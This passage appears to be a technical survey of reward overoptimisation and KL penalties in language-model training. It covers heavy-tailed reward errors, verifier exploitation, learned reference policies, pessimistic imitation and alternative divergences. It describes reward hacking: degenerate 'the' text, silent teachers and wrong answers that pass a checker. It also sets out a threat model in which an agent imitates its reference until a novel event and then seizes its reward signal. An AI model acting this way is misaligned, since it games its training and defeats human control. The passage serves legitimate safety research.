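Under a KL penalty, the tail that matters is that of whichever number the designer puts in the objective, even though Zhou calls the logit result the true tail. If a logit has the tail exp(−t), the corresponding odds have the tail 1/t, so the same classifier can supply a bounded reward (the probability), a light-tailed one (the logit) or a heavy-tailed one (the odds). *Best-of-Tails* (2026) applies the Hill estimator to 1/(1 − r), where r is a reward between 0 and 1, to measure how crowded the scores are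 near the maximum. A high tail index on that scale is not a sign of catastrophic Goodhart. Uniformly distributed rewards, for example, have an index of 1, but no policy can raise their average by more than 0.5.

Kwa and colleagues produced the failure deliberately. They trained Pythia 1B with PPO, treated a reward model's score as true utility, and added a heavy-tailed error based on how often "the" appeared. The program adjusted the KL penalty to hold the divergence near a target. Midway through training, the model wrote reasonable text with too many uses of "the". Later it wrote little except "the", and the proxy reward passed a billion. So training can reach a heavy tail when more of some feature always earns more reward, though the failure in this case was easy to notice.

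### Overoptimisation in 2022

If reward models are light-tailed, something else has to explain why optimising them too hard makes language models worse. The standard measurements come from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They needed too many comparisons to pay for human ratings, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and they trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then optimised a language model against a proxy and measured how the gold score changed.

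The gold score rose and then fell. Write d for the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, and a and b for constants fitted to each setting. The change in gold score was close to

d(a − b d) for best-of-n, and d(a − b log d) for reinforcement learning.

The improvement is all gone at four times the KL divergence of its peak under the best-of-n formula, and at 7.4 times under the reinforcement learning formula. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000 (about 6 nats), and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000 (about 10 nats).

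Larger proxies and more data reduced the damage. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies were hardly better than chance. A larger language model started from a higher gold score and gained less from optimisation, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence as a smaller model's. Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n to make the same progress.

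Gao and colleagues also varied the KL penalty. At any given divergence, a penalised run had a higher proxy score than an unpenalised one, as the theory predicts, since the penalty favours the most proxy reward per nat of divergence. The gold score was no higher and depended only on how far the policy had moved, so the penalty had the same effect as stopping training early. They therefore set the penalty to zero in their other experiments, but warned that the result might depend on their training settings.

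The same kind of curve appears without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studies methods that train a language model directly on human comparisons. GPT-4 compared the trained model's answers with reference answers, and the reinforcement-learning formula fitted the resulting win rates with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. Correcting for answer length didn't remove the decline and may have made it worse.

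### Which errors make true utility fall?

Gao and colleagues rule out independent normal errors as an explanation for declining true utility. Such errors waste some of the optimisation, as in the previous section, but true utility still rises by a fixed fraction of any rise in proxy score, Var(G)/(Var(G) + Var(X)), so it never declines.

Kwa and colleagues attribute the decline to dependence between error and utility. Outputs that the proxy overrates may have features that people actively dislike. Alternatively, they say, OpenAI's reward models may have had heavy-tailed errors, or a better search might find heavy tails in open models too.

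The curves alone can't settle this, because independent heavy-tailed errors can also make true utility rise and then fall. Kwa and colleagues simulated best-of-n for n up to 65,536, with utility and error drawn independently. True utility kept rising when the error was normally distributed. With moderately heavy-tailed errors, it usually peaked at an n between 100 and 1,000 and then declined. With an extremely heavy-tailed error, it never rose noticeably.

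A fall below the starting point would be better evidence. Independent errors can't cause such a fall when an agent accepts only high scores (see the previous section), and the same argument applies to any method that favours outputs more strongly the higher they score.

Dependence can cause such a fall with very light tails. Suppose the proxy reward U is normally distributed under the reference with standard deviation 1, and true utility is G = U − U²/8. U could stand for how thorough an answer looks, which is helpful up to a point and tiresome after it. The error, U²/8, has a tail of about exp(−4t). The best policy for each β then gives:

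| KL divergence | Gain in proxy reward | Gain in true utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 nats | 1 | 0.88 |
| 2 nats | 2 | 1.5 |
| 8 nats | 4 | 2 |
| 18 nats | 6 | 1.5 |
| 32 nats | 8 | 0 |
| 50 nats | 10 | −2.5 |

The last column equals d(√2 − d/4), which has the same form as the best-of-n curve. The proxy's correlation with true utility is 0.98 under the reference policy, so checking its accuracy on ordinary outputs would have revealed almost nothing wrong.

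### When dependence is harmless

Majka and El-Mhamdi seem at first to contradict this, since they conclude that when goal and error are both light-tailed, dependence doesn't change the outcome. They consider an agent that accepts only outputs above a proxy threshold, and they distinguish four outcomes as the threshold rises:

- No Goodhart: the proxy stays correlated with true utility among the accepted outputs, and true utility goes to its maximum.
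- Benign: the correlation fades to zero, but true utility still goes to its maximum.
- Weak: true utility stays below some level short of its maximum.
- Strong: true utility goes to its minimum.

Their summary of earlier results and their own is as follows:

| True utility | Error | Independent | Dependent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light-tailed | Light-tailed | Benign | Benign |
| Light-tailed | Heavy-tailed | Weak, and worse for heavier tails | Strong |
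| Heavy-tailed | Light-tailed | No Goodhart | Not studied |
| Heavy-tailed | Heavy-tailed | Depends on which tail is heavier | Not studied |

The two results under "Dependent" each cover one family of distributions. The strong result comes from the earlier example, in which large errors occur mainly when true utility is near zero. The benign result assumes that G and X are jointly normal and that G has the larger variance. Joint normality makes the relation between proxy and goal linear, so under a KL penalty average true utility changes in proportion to d and can't rise and then fall. In the example with U − U²/8, the relation is curved, and optimisation does harm even though G has 33 times the variance of the error.

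Negative dependence can raise the average true utility that their formula gives at a fixed proxy threshold, while reducing the gain in true utility for a fixed KL divergence. Let Var(G) = 4 and Var(X) = 1. At a high proxy threshold m, average true utility among accepted outputs is about 0.8m if the covariance is 0 and about m if it is −1. But high scores are rarer when the covariance is −1, and for a fixed KL divergence the gain is about 3 per cent smaller.

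*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) argues that the strong form is plausibly the default, because real errors are unlikely to meet the narrow conditions for anything better. The mathematics doesn't show how common each kind of dependence is, so that remains a judgement about real reward models.

### Rewards with no tail at all

When a program checks answers, the reward is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, so no output can have an extreme score. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) studies what happens when the checker passes some wrong answers, assuming that it passes every correct one. The reward then depends only on the total pass rate, so a policy that always passes with wrong answers scores as well as one that is always right.

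Training can shift a policy towards wrong answers that pass. In the simplest case, there is one correct response, one wrong response that passes and one that fails, each with its own adjustable parameter. Training reinforces the correct response and the passing error in proportion to how often each occurs, so if the error is already more common, its odds against the correct response grow. In a neural network, responses share parameters, and passing errors can gain on correct answers even when they start out rarer. This can happen if the changes that make correct answers likelier than failing ones also favour passing errors over correct answers.

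They tested this by training a small language model, Qwen2-0.5B, to replace the digits in a sequence according to given rules. The checker tested only the last two digits, and each prompt contained a hint with the right ending and a wrong beginning. After training, the model's answers to new prompts passed the check 99.4 per cent of the time but were correct only 2.2 per cent of the time. The task was designed to be exploitable, so these figures show that this kind of failure can happen, but not how often it does.

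A KL penalty helps somewhat. Correct answers and passing errors receive the same reward, so the best policy keeps the reference's ratio between them. If the reference is correct 30 per cent of the time, passes with errors 30 per cent and fails 40 per cent, the best policy at β = 0.5 is correct 46 per cent of the time and passes with errors 46 per cent. Because the two shares stay equal, the policy can never be correct more than half the time.

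But training may stop well short of that policy. Moya and colleagues prove that if training starts at the reference and follows the exact gradient, the divergence never exceeds (1 − p₀)/β, where p₀ is the initial pass rate. The probability of passing errors can then change by at most the square root of half that divergence. In this example with β = 10, the divergence is at most 0.04 nats, so passing errors stay below about 44 per cent. At β = 0.5, they could reach 93 per cent within the bound. The penalty limits movement away from the reference in any direction, so it also pulls back a policy that has become more accurate than the reference.

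If nothing else is known about the task, no rule that uses only the checker's verdicts can guarantee that training updates make the model more correct. Suppose someone swapped the labels of the correct answers and the wrong answers that pass the checker. The verdicts, the training data and the KL penalty would stay the same, but any update that helped before would now do harm. Moya and colleagues get around this limit by auditing some of the passing answers for correctness and adjusting the training updates accordingly. When they audited a quarter of the passing answers, the digit model was correct 95.2 per cent of the time.

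### What if true utility is heavy-tailed?

Most of the theory assumes that true utility is light-tailed. In online discussion of the catastrophic Goodhart results, one reader expected utility and error to have extremely heavy tails, about equally heavy, and concluded that almost any outcome was possible. Kwa's side agreed that a KL limit alone would not determine the outcome in that case, but expected errors to have the heavier tail. Everyday metrics tend to work only because people revise them when they notice problems, and reinforcement learning agents that exploit a flawed reward often reach very high scores.

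If error and true utility are independent and the agent accepts only outputs that score above a high threshold t, the average true utility of those outputs depends heavily on which tail is heavier. Suppose the probability that the error exceeds t falls as t⁻². If true utility has the same tail, it accounts for half of the extreme scores, and the average grows with the threshold. If its tail is t⁻³, only about 1/t of the accepted outputs have high true utility, but they average about 1.5t each, so they add a constant 1.5 to the overall average. With t⁻⁴, the gain goes to zero as the threshold rises. Without independence, the result depends on how good the most overrated outputs are. Continual retraining of the reward model might keep its errors smaller than the real differences in utility, but none of these theorems covers a reward that changes during training.

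Heavy-tailed harms would also weaken inferences about errors from measured rewards. Kwa and colleagues treat light-tailed rewards as strong evidence of light-tailed errors, because otherwise G and X would both need heavy tails that cancel. That cancellation seems quite natural if some outputs are disastrous and the reward model rates them as merely poor. The error on those outputs is then about as large as the harm, but the scores don't reveal it.

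A bounded reward still gives some protection here. With rewards between 0 and 1 and β = 0.5, the best policy makes any output at most e² (about 7.4) times as likely as the reference does. The expected harm from disasters is therefore at most about 7.4 times the harm under the reference, which is reassuring only if the reference almost never causes them.

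## Does a KL penalty protect when the reference policy is a learned imitation?

A KL penalty toward a learned imitation doesn't reliably protect, because an agent can stay close to the imitation while doing things that the imitated people would never do. Designers usually have no formula for the policy they trust, such as the behaviour of careful humans, so they train a model to predict what those people do and use it as the reference policy. The base model in language-model training is an example, since it learned to predict text that people wrote.

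Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that a capable agent can exploit whatever the imitation is unsure about. The problem arises even if the reward has an upper limit, so it's separate from the heavy-tailed errors discussed in the previous two sections.

### Close to the imitation, far from the person

KL divergence doesn't obey the triangle inequality, which ensures for ordinary distances that if A is near B and B is near C, then A can't be very far from C. Let τ be the trusted policy, π0 the learned imitation and π the agent's policy. In Cohen and colleagues' example, τ never takes a certain action, π0 takes it with probability ε/2 for some small ε, and π copies π0 exactly. Then KL(π‖π0) is zero and KL(τ‖π0) is less than ε, but KL(π‖τ) is infinite.

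Training an imitation on human data lowers KL(τ‖π0), which barely rises when the imitation gives a small probability to actions that people never take. If it gives a probability of one in a million to such an action, KL(τ‖π0) is about a millionth of a nat, so correcting the mistake would barely improve the imitation's training score. But an agent allowed a KL divergence of one nat from the imitation can take that action about 9.5 per cent of the time.

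### What a Bayesian imitator can't rule out

More data might seem to solve this by teaching the imitation what people never do. Cohen and colleagues test that idea on an ideal learner, a Bayesian imitator, which starts with many hypotheses about how the demonstrator chooses actions. Each hypothesis is a policy ν with a prior weight w(ν). After seeing an action, the imitator multiplies each weight by the probability that the hypothesis gave to that action, then rescales the weights to sum to 1. Its prediction, written ξ, is the weighted average of the hypotheses' predictions:

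ξ(a|history) = Σ w(ν|history) ν(a|history).

Their imitator uses Solomonoff induction, a theory of prediction that Ray Solomonoff developed in the 1960s. Roughly, its hypotheses are all the policies that a computer program can generate, and a program ℓ bits long has a prior weight of 2^(−ℓ). Each extra bit halves the weight, so simpler hypotheses start with more weight.

The Kolmogorov complexity K of an object is the length of the shortest program that produces it. A string of a million zeros has low complexity because a short loop can print it, whereas a typical record of a million coin tosses has a complexity of about a million bits. For an event E, K(E) is the length of the shortest program that checks whether a history belongs to E. Changing the programming language changes these lengths by at most a constant.

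Suppose the imitator is learning from a driver in a town where it has never snowed, and it considers only two programs that could describe the driver. One always stops at red lights, and the other stops at them until the first snowfall and never again. If the second program is ten bits longer, its prior weight is 1,024 times smaller. That ratio stays the same after a million snowless days, because the two programs make identical predictions on all of them.

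On the first snowy day, the imitator therefore gives a probability of about 1 in 1,000 to driving through a red light. An agent rewarded for saving time can run the light, which adds 6.9 nats to its KL divergence from the imitator. The imitator treats this action as further evidence about the driver. Only the second hypothesis allowed it, so the imitator now predicts that the driver will run every light. The agent can then keep running lights without adding to the divergence.

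### A one-time cost for switching

Theorem 1 generalises this example. Let U be a utility function that gives each possible history a number between 0 and 1. Let E be an event that has just happened for the first time, and let V* be the highest expected utility that any policy can achieve from here, according to the predictor's model of the world. For any v below V*, there is a policy π with expected utility above v and

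KL(π‖ξ) < Δ log 2, where Δ = K(U) + K(E) + K(v·p) + d.

Here p is the probability that the predictor gave to the history so far, and d is a constant. The divergence covers the rest of the agent's lifetime, for whatever sequence of observations makes it largest. (The published statement divides Δ by log 2, but the proof supports multiplying, which gives a bound about half as large in nats.)

The proof of the theorem pairs any program among the imitator's hypotheses with a modified version that behaves identically until E happens, then searches for a policy with expected utility above v and follows it. The modified program needs extra code to recognise E, compute U, specify when the search can stop, and carry out the search. This code adds at most Δ bits, so the modified program has at least 2^(−Δ) times the weight of the original.

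The two programs make the same predictions until E happens, so the data can't change that ratio. Summed over all the original programs, the versions that switch to the high-scoring policy when E happens hold at least 2^(−Δ) of the imitator's total weight. The imitator therefore gives every future sequence of actions at least 2^(−Δ) times the probability that this policy gives it. The logarithm of the policy's probability divided by the imitator's is at most Δ log 2, however long the sequence is.

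Δ doesn't depend on the demonstrator's behaviour, so the KL penalty for switching to the high-scoring policy has the same upper limit even if the demonstrator would never follow that policy.

The term K(v·p) can be kept small even though p depends on a long and messy history, because v can be any number below V* and we can choose it to make the product easy to write down. If p is about 2^(−1,000,000), then about 36 bits, plus a constant, are enough to specify a product that puts v within 1 per cent of V*.

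The theorem matters for safety if policies with nearly the highest possible reward are dangerous. Cohen and colleagues consider an agent whose utility is the sum of the rewards it receives, and assume it can keep reward near the maximum permanently only by taking control of the reward signal from people. The program for adding up rewards is very short. The agent could then imitate the reference policy, incurring no KL penalty, until something simple and unprecedented happens, and then take control.

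Whether the KL limit allows the agent to make this switch depends on Δ, which nobody has calculated for a realistic case. Cohen and colleagues describe d as small, about the amount of code needed for a search tree, Bayes' rule and a few if-statements. If Δ were 1,000 bits, the bound would be 693 nats, so the theorem would not show that a total limit of 10 or 20 nats is unsafe. But a limit of 0.01 nats per token allows 693 nats after about 69,000 tokens, so a long-running agent could make the switch without exceeding it.

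### How slowly more data helps

The amount of training data affects Δ mainly through K(E), because simple events are more likely to have happened already in a longer history. This effect is extremely weak. By Proposition 2, the complexity of the simplest unprecedented event that will happen after time t grows more slowly in t than every computable function that tends to infinity, including log t and log log t.

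The proof uses events of the form "it is now step T", each of which happens only once. Such an event is about as complex as the number T, and there are always simple numbers still to come, such as the next power of ten. Specifying which power of ten comes next takes about three bits after a million steps and about four after a trillion. A million times more data therefore increases K(E)'s contribution to the KL penalty for switching at the next power of ten by less than one nat.

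The proposition doesn't limit how long the agent must wait, and the simplest future event could come long after the agent has stopped running. Waiting for the next power of ten can take nine times as long as the agent has already existed. But real situations contain many other kinds of novelty. Cohen and colleagues give the example of self-driving cars, whose developers keep meeting new road conditions despite enormous datasets. The whole bound can also grow faster than K(E), because K(v·p) may increase. If p fell from 2^(−1,000,000) to 2^(−1,000,000,000), the earlier estimate of 36 bits would rise to about 47.

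Cohen and colleagues conclude that designers shouldn't aim for ideal Bayesian imitation when they train a reference policy. They prove that total variation distance, another common measure, does worse than KL divergence even when the reference is the trusted policy itself, so they don't blame the choice of KL.

### A teacher who says nothing

To look for the same behaviour in a real model, Cohen and colleagues trained an agent to play a teacher in a written conversation. Mixtral-8x7B, an off-the-shelf language model, played the student and was also the teacher's reference policy. After each student reply, the teacher received a reward between 0 and 1 based on a second model's rating of how positive the reply was. An episode ended when the transcript reached 256 tokens.

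Cohen and colleagues first tried the usual fixed penalty per token, but couldn't find a value that worked. Once the agent discovered a strategy with high enough reward, the penalty hardly affected it, and with a larger penalty the agent never learned anything. They replaced the penalty with a strict KL budget for the whole episode. At each token, the network chose how much of the remaining budget to use, and the program mixed its output with the reference's to match that amount. Three agents had a budget of 20 nats. Four had 10 nats, but Cohen and colleagues discarded one of these because it earned much less reward than the others.

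The trained teachers often said nothing. When the student also replied with nothing, the reply counted as neutral and earned a reward of 0.5, and short exchanges left room for more replies before the episode ended. Much of the KL divergence came from the first few empty turns, and further silence added little. With a limit of 20 nats, an agent could also switch from double to single line spacing, which made room for still more rewards. That switch didn't fit within a limit of 10 nats, and the agent was less consistently silent.

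As with the driver in the snow, once a transcript contains several empty turns, the reference policy assigns a higher probability to another, so the agent incurs most of the KL penalty when it starts the pattern.

Cohen and colleagues had another language model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, compare pairs of transcripts. It usually preferred the teacher with less optimisation:

| Teachers compared | Less optimised teacher judged better | Less optimised teacher judged more complex or unpredictable |
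|---|---|---|
| Reference and 10-nat agent | 84.7% | 71.0% |
| Reference and 20-nat agent | 88.7% | 96.0% |
| 10-nat and 20-nat agents | 82.3% | 85.7% |

Cohen and colleagues then trained the agents further with episodes of 512 tokens and the same total budgets. Although this halved the average divergence per token, the 10-nat agents gave empty responses about as often as before, and the 20-nat agents gave them more often. In a longer episode, more of the conversation takes place after the switch. They therefore recommend measuring total divergence instead of divergence per token.

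It's less clear that the agents moved far from human behaviour. A divergence of 10 nats is enough to make behaviour found in one in 22,000 conversations routine. Cohen and colleagues doubt that teachers who repeatedly say nothing in reply to a student are even that common in the training data, so they infer that the agents diverged from the human data by more than 10 nats. But they didn't directly measure how common such teachers are, and internet text could contain many damaged or unfinished transcripts. If silent teachers are common there, Mixtral may have imitated its data accurately, and the problem would be that the data include behaviour nobody wanted.

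The experiment also doesn't test the theorem's link between high reward and simplicity. The proof relies on a near-optimal policy having a short description, such as "search for a policy that scores well". Silence is probably near-optimal for this reward, but that isn't why it is simple. As Cohen and colleagues acknowledge, the experiment supports the rest of the argument, that an agent can steer an imitation into simple behaviour the demonstrators wouldn't show while incurring only a small KL penalty.

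### From an ideal predictor to a trained network

Whether Theorem 1 applies to language models depends on how much they resemble Solomonoff induction, which no computer can carry out exactly. We might expect some resemblance because language models are trained to minimise KL(τ‖π0), the objective that suits a Bayesian predictor. There is also evidence that neural networks favour simple patterns. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) cites several recent papers that attribute the success of deep learning to how well it approximates Solomonoff induction.

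But the prior in the theorem penalises only a program's length, not its running time. The modified programs in the proof search through policies for as long as necessary, which could be longer than the age of the universe. A language model does a fixed amount of computation for each token, so it can't give weight to what that search would find by running the search. It can still give weight to strategies that are simple and quick to compute, such as staying silent.

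A trained network may also be overconfident about situations it hasn't seen, which could make it a stricter reference than an ideal Bayesian one, though not necessarily a better one. In *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* (2022), a KL penalty toward a policy learned from demonstrations slowed the agent's learning and sometimes prevented it. A non-parametric reference, which predicts by comparing new situations with stored demonstrations, corrected the problem on difficult control tasks.

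Cohen and colleagues argue that Solomonoff induction is a formal version of very careful, open-minded reasoning. If such reasoning makes a poor reference policy, they see reason to worry as real predictors become more careful and open-minded. This is a reasonable warning about a trend, but it doesn't establish how large the KL penalty, in nats, would be for any particular dangerous strategy with a current model as the reference policy.

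### Taking the lowest probability instead of the average

The Bayesian imitator fails because it averages over hypotheses, so a single hypothesis can make an action possible. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) proposes replacing it with a pessimistic imitator, which gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible hypothesis gives it. These minimums usually add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability that the imitator asks the demonstrator for help.

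Suppose a car meets an unfamiliar obstacle, and three hypotheses about the driver remain plausible:

| Action | Hypothesis A, weight 0.6 | Hypothesis B, weight 0.3 | Hypothesis C, weight 0.1 | Average | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brake | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.63 | 0.5 |
| Steer around it | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.35 | 0.2 |
| Drive into it | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.02 | 0 |
| Ask for help | – | – | – | 0 | 0.3 |

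An agent that always drove into the obstacle would have a KL divergence of 3.9 nats if its reference were the average, but driving into it even occasionally would make the divergence infinite if the reference were the minimum.

A parameter α determines which hypotheses count as plausible. The imitator ranks them by weight and keeps each one whose weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and those ranked above it. At α = 0.05, all three hypotheses stay. At α = 0.2, the imitator drops C, and the minimum probability of steering around the obstacle rises to 0.3. If C describes the driver correctly, the imitator then overestimates how often the driver would steer around the obstacle.

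The true policy τ must therefore stay among the plausible hypotheses. If α is less than δ times τ's prior weight, this happens at every step with probability at least 1 − δ. The minimum can then never exceed τ's own probability for any action. Since lowering the reference's probabilities can only raise the divergence, we get

KL(π‖pessimistic imitator) ≥ KL(π‖τ).

Any agent within b nats of the pessimistic imitator is therefore also within b nats of the trusted policy. An ordinary imitator doesn't give this guarantee, because KL divergence doesn't satisfy the triangle inequality. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues describe the change as replacing the rule "Don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "Don't do anything I mightn't do".

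The guarantee makes the imitation as safe a reference as the trusted policy. But a KL budget rules out only actions the demonstrators would never take, so even a small budget may let the agent make their rare accidents common.

### The cost of asking

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda tested their imitator on a simulated travel agency, where it had to learn one employee's restaurant recommendations for three demanding clients. It had about half a million hypotheses. In 20 runs of 32,768 steps, it asked for help an average of 487 times per run and never lost a client. About three-eighths of the steps called for a recommendation, so it asked for help on around 4 per cent of those steps.

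The general guarantee is much weaker. If q is the probability of asking at a given step, the expected sum of q³ over all time is at most

|A| α⁻³ (24/w + 12),

where |A| is the number of possible actions and w is the prior weight of the true policy. For the travel agency, which used α = 10⁻¹⁴, this comes to about 2 × 10⁵⁰. The bound also allows the imitator to keep asking forever, as long as it asks less and less often. If q were 1/√t at step t, for instance, the sum of the cubes would be finite, but the imitator would ask about 2,000 times in the first million steps.

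Designers would also have to choose α without knowing w, and the true policy must be among the hypotheses. A set of programs that a computer can search is unlikely to contain an exact description of a human being. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda think a close approximation might be enough, but they don't prove it.

An agent with this reference must sometimes be allowed to take no action, because every available policy may be too far from the reference. The agent may also be unable to use good strategies that no demonstrator would have considered. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues expect the method to allow "decently-superhuman performance" but not the best possible.

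The main obstacle is that nobody knows how to approximate the pessimistic imitator well for a large language model. One could train several networks and take the lowest probability any of them gives to each token. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues hesitate to recommend this where mistakes could be catastrophic, unless there is a strong argument that the networks cover all the relevant hypotheses. Training several networks on the same data may not provide that coverage. If each network resembles a Bayesian imitator, it already averages over many hypotheses and gives some probability to the same simple, dangerous behaviour, so the minimum across the networks is still above zero.

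### Later work on abstaining and asking for help

A practical relative of the minimum rule appears in Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*. Their algorithm combines k models, of which it assumes that s are safe, without knowing which ones. It draws an output from a randomly chosen model and accepts it with probability

(average of the s lowest probabilities) / (average of all k probabilities).

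If three models assign an output probabilities of 0.01, 0.01 and 0.4, and s is 2, the algorithm accepts that output 7 per cent of the time. After R rejections, it gives no answer. The chance of an unsafe output is at most R times the average chance for the s safest models, however "unsafe" is defined.

This method is useful only if the models overlap. If each round has a 10 per cent chance of accepting an output, 20 rounds end without an answer 12 per cent of the time. With a 0.1 per cent chance, that rises to 98 per cent. Kalai and colleagues warn that even harmless language models may overlap very little, and their experiments use artificial distributions and images. *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) replaces the refusal with a choice among the rejected outputs that came closest to acceptance. The user always gets an answer, but the models may disagree on it.

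*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) describes another approach, in which an agent acts on its own in situations similar to those it has already asked about and consults a mentor in the rest. The aim is for the agent to avoid catastrophe nearly as well as the mentor over its whole life. This is demanding because small risks accumulate. An agent that avoids catastrophe with probability 99.99 per cent at each step has a 37 per cent chance of getting through 10,000 steps without one.

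Ebtekar and Cohen drop the KL penalty and instead restrain a Bayesian agent through its own uncertainty about new situations. The true rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's prior allows rewards as low as −L. When something simple happens for the first time, the agent can't rule out that the lowest reward will follow forever, for the same reason the Bayesian imitator couldn't rule out a sudden change in the driver. If L is large enough, this possibility lowers the agent's expected value below −1, and the program hands control to a trusted mentor.

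They prove that the agent's own optimising policy never triggers an event E before a mentor does, provided that

L ≥ 2^(K(E)+C)

for some constant C. Each extra bit in the description of E doubles the L required. It also doubles the upper limit on how many times the agent may have to hand over control because its expected value is too low. That limit is still finite, and the agent eventually performs about as well as its best mentor or better at almost all times.

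This agent is also impossible to compute, and Ebtekar and Cohen report no experiments. The agent treats good surprises like bad ones, so it may never reach an outcome that its mentors can't reach first. They also note that it might build a successor without the same restriction, and that a mentor who took over the original agent might be unable to stop the successor.

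## Would a different divergence, or a different place to apply it, do better?

A stricter divergence than KL prevents catastrophic Goodhart for many heavy-tailed rewards. In tasks with many steps, penalising changes in the states an agent visits also helps, because small changes in its actions can add up. Neither method corrects the proxy reward, so true utility can still fall.

Divergences differ in how fast they grow when a rare output becomes common. Suppose the reference policy produces some output with probability p, and a new policy produces it 1 per cent of the time but otherwise copies the reference:

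| Measure | p = 1 in a million | p = 1 in a trillion |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation distance | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| KL divergence | 0.08 nats | 0.22 nats |
| Chi-squared divergence | 100 | 100 million |
| Largest probability ratio | 10,000 | 10 billion |

Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities two policies give to the same event, so it hardly depends on how rare the output was. KL divergence grows with the logarithm of 1/p, while the last two measures grow in proportion to 1/p.

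### Chi-squared divergence

The chi-squared divergence is the average, under the reference, of the squared relative change in probability:

χ²(π‖π0) = Σ π0(a) (π(a)/π0(a) − 1)².

It limits the gain in average proxy reward in a few lines. With μ for the reference's average reward, the gain is the sum of (π − π0)(U − μ) over outputs. Write each term as √π0 (U − μ) times (π − π0)/√π0. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a sum of products is at most the square root of the product of the two sums of squares, which here are the variance of U and the chi-squared divergence. So

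gain in U ≤ √( Var₀(U) χ²(π‖π0) ).

The KL bound requires the average of exp(U/β) to be finite, but the chi-squared bound requires only a finite variance. The t⁻³ tail has a variance of 0.75. In the construction where the KL penalty failed, raising the threshold from 1,000 to 100,000 lowers the KL divergence from 0.15 to 0.0024 nats but raises the chi-squared divergence from about 100,000 to 10 million. The inequality implies that a policy needs a chi-squared divergence of at least 300 to gain 15 units of reward, and the true minimum is about 665.

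The same inequality limits how far average true utility can move in either direction. If G has a standard deviation of 1 under the reference, a policy with a chi-squared divergence of 0.01 can't change G's average by more than 0.1. This holds even if G has a heavy tail of very bad outcomes, as long as its variance is finite.

The protection disappears when the reward has infinite variance. For example, if the reward exceeds t with probability t^(−1.5) under the reference policy, its mean is 3. A policy that raises this probability to 10/t at a threshold of t = 100 million increases the average reward by about 30, with a chi-squared divergence of 0.01. The divergence is even smaller at higher thresholds.

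### Rényi divergences

Rényi divergences form a family that includes both KL and, after taking a logarithm, chi-squared. For an order ρ above 1,

D_ρ(π‖π0) = (1/(ρ − 1)) log Σ π0(a) (π(a)/π0(a))^ρ.

The Rényi divergence of order ρ becomes the KL divergence as ρ approaches 1, equals log(1 + χ²) at ρ = 2, and becomes the logarithm of the largest probability ratio as ρ goes to infinity. It never decreases as ρ rises, so the same numerical limit is at least as strict at a higher order. If an event has a one-in-a-million chance under the reference policy, a limit of one nat lets an agent cause it up to 9.5 per cent of the time under KL, but at most 0.13 per cent of the time at order 2.

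By Hölder's inequality, which generalises Cauchy–Schwarz, a limit at order ρ bounds the average reward if the average of |U|^(ρ/(ρ − 1)) is finite. For the t^(−1.5) tail, this condition holds for every ρ above 3.

In their work on tail-aware bounds, Zhang and colleagues derive the best policy under a Rényi limit. It multiplies the reference probability of each output by

(U − c)^(1/(ρ − 1))

if the reward is above a threshold c, and gives the output probability zero otherwise. (If the limit is too loose to matter, the policy simply picks the outputs with the highest reward.) At order 2, an output 10 units above the threshold gets ten times the multiplier of an output 1 unit above it. Exponential tilting with β = 1 would give it about 8,100 times the multiplier.

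The multiplier's slower growth limits the influence of extreme rewards. Zhang and colleagues credit the cut-off, but it only removes outputs with low rewards. The cut-off can be a drawback. In the t⁻³ example, the policy that raises the average reward from 1.5 to 16.5 with the smallest chi-squared divergence from the reference never produces the outputs that the reference produces 99.4 per cent of the time.

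They also prove a bound for sub-Weibull rewards, whose tails shrink at least as fast as exp(−t^θ) for some positive θ, up to scaling. The gain in proxy reward is at most a constant plus a multiple of (D_ρ + constant)^(1/θ). For a tail of exp(−√t), this bound grows with the square of the divergence, whereas the Cauchy–Schwarz bound is of order exp(D₂/2). The new bound is therefore much tighter at large divergences, but it is loose at small ones because it stays above zero even when the policy equals the reference. It also doesn't apply to power-law tails such as t⁻³, which Cauchy–Schwarz covers.

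A bound on the proxy doesn't prevent true utility from falling. In the earlier example of a harmful action with proxy reward 1 and true utility −1, the proxy stays between 0 and 1. With a 50/50 reference and a chi-squared penalty of weight 0.5, the policy that maximises the penalised proxy reward takes the harmful action 75 per cent of the time, which lowers expected true utility from −0.5 to −0.75.

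To test Rényi penalties, Zhang and colleagues trained a language model with 1.5 billion parameters against a small reward model, and used a stronger reward model as a stand-in for true utility. They made the training reward heavy-tailed by raising each score to the 6th, 8th or 10th power and keeping its sign, so that at the 8th power a score of 3 became 6,561. With a KL penalty, the stronger model's score rose and then collapsed as the policy moved away from the reference, whereas with Rényi penalties of orders from 2 to 10 it usually rose and levelled off.

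In another test, the policy searched for token sequences that a large reward model overrates, including nonsense, so nobody had to add the heavy tail by hand. With KL, the score from a separate reward model again rose and then fell, which did not happen with orders 2 and 4. But both tests used a weight of 1 for every order. Higher orders give larger divergences, so the same weight penalizes the policy more strongly, which may explain part of their advantage.

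### Capping the probability ratio

At the far end of the Rényi family, a designer limits the largest ratio π(a)/π0(a). Jessica Taylor's quantilizer, proposed in 2016, does this by ranking the reference's possible outputs and choosing at random from, say, the best 1 per cent by probability. No output then becomes more than 100 times as likely as it was. For any cost c that is never negative,

E_π[c] ≤ 100 E₀[c].

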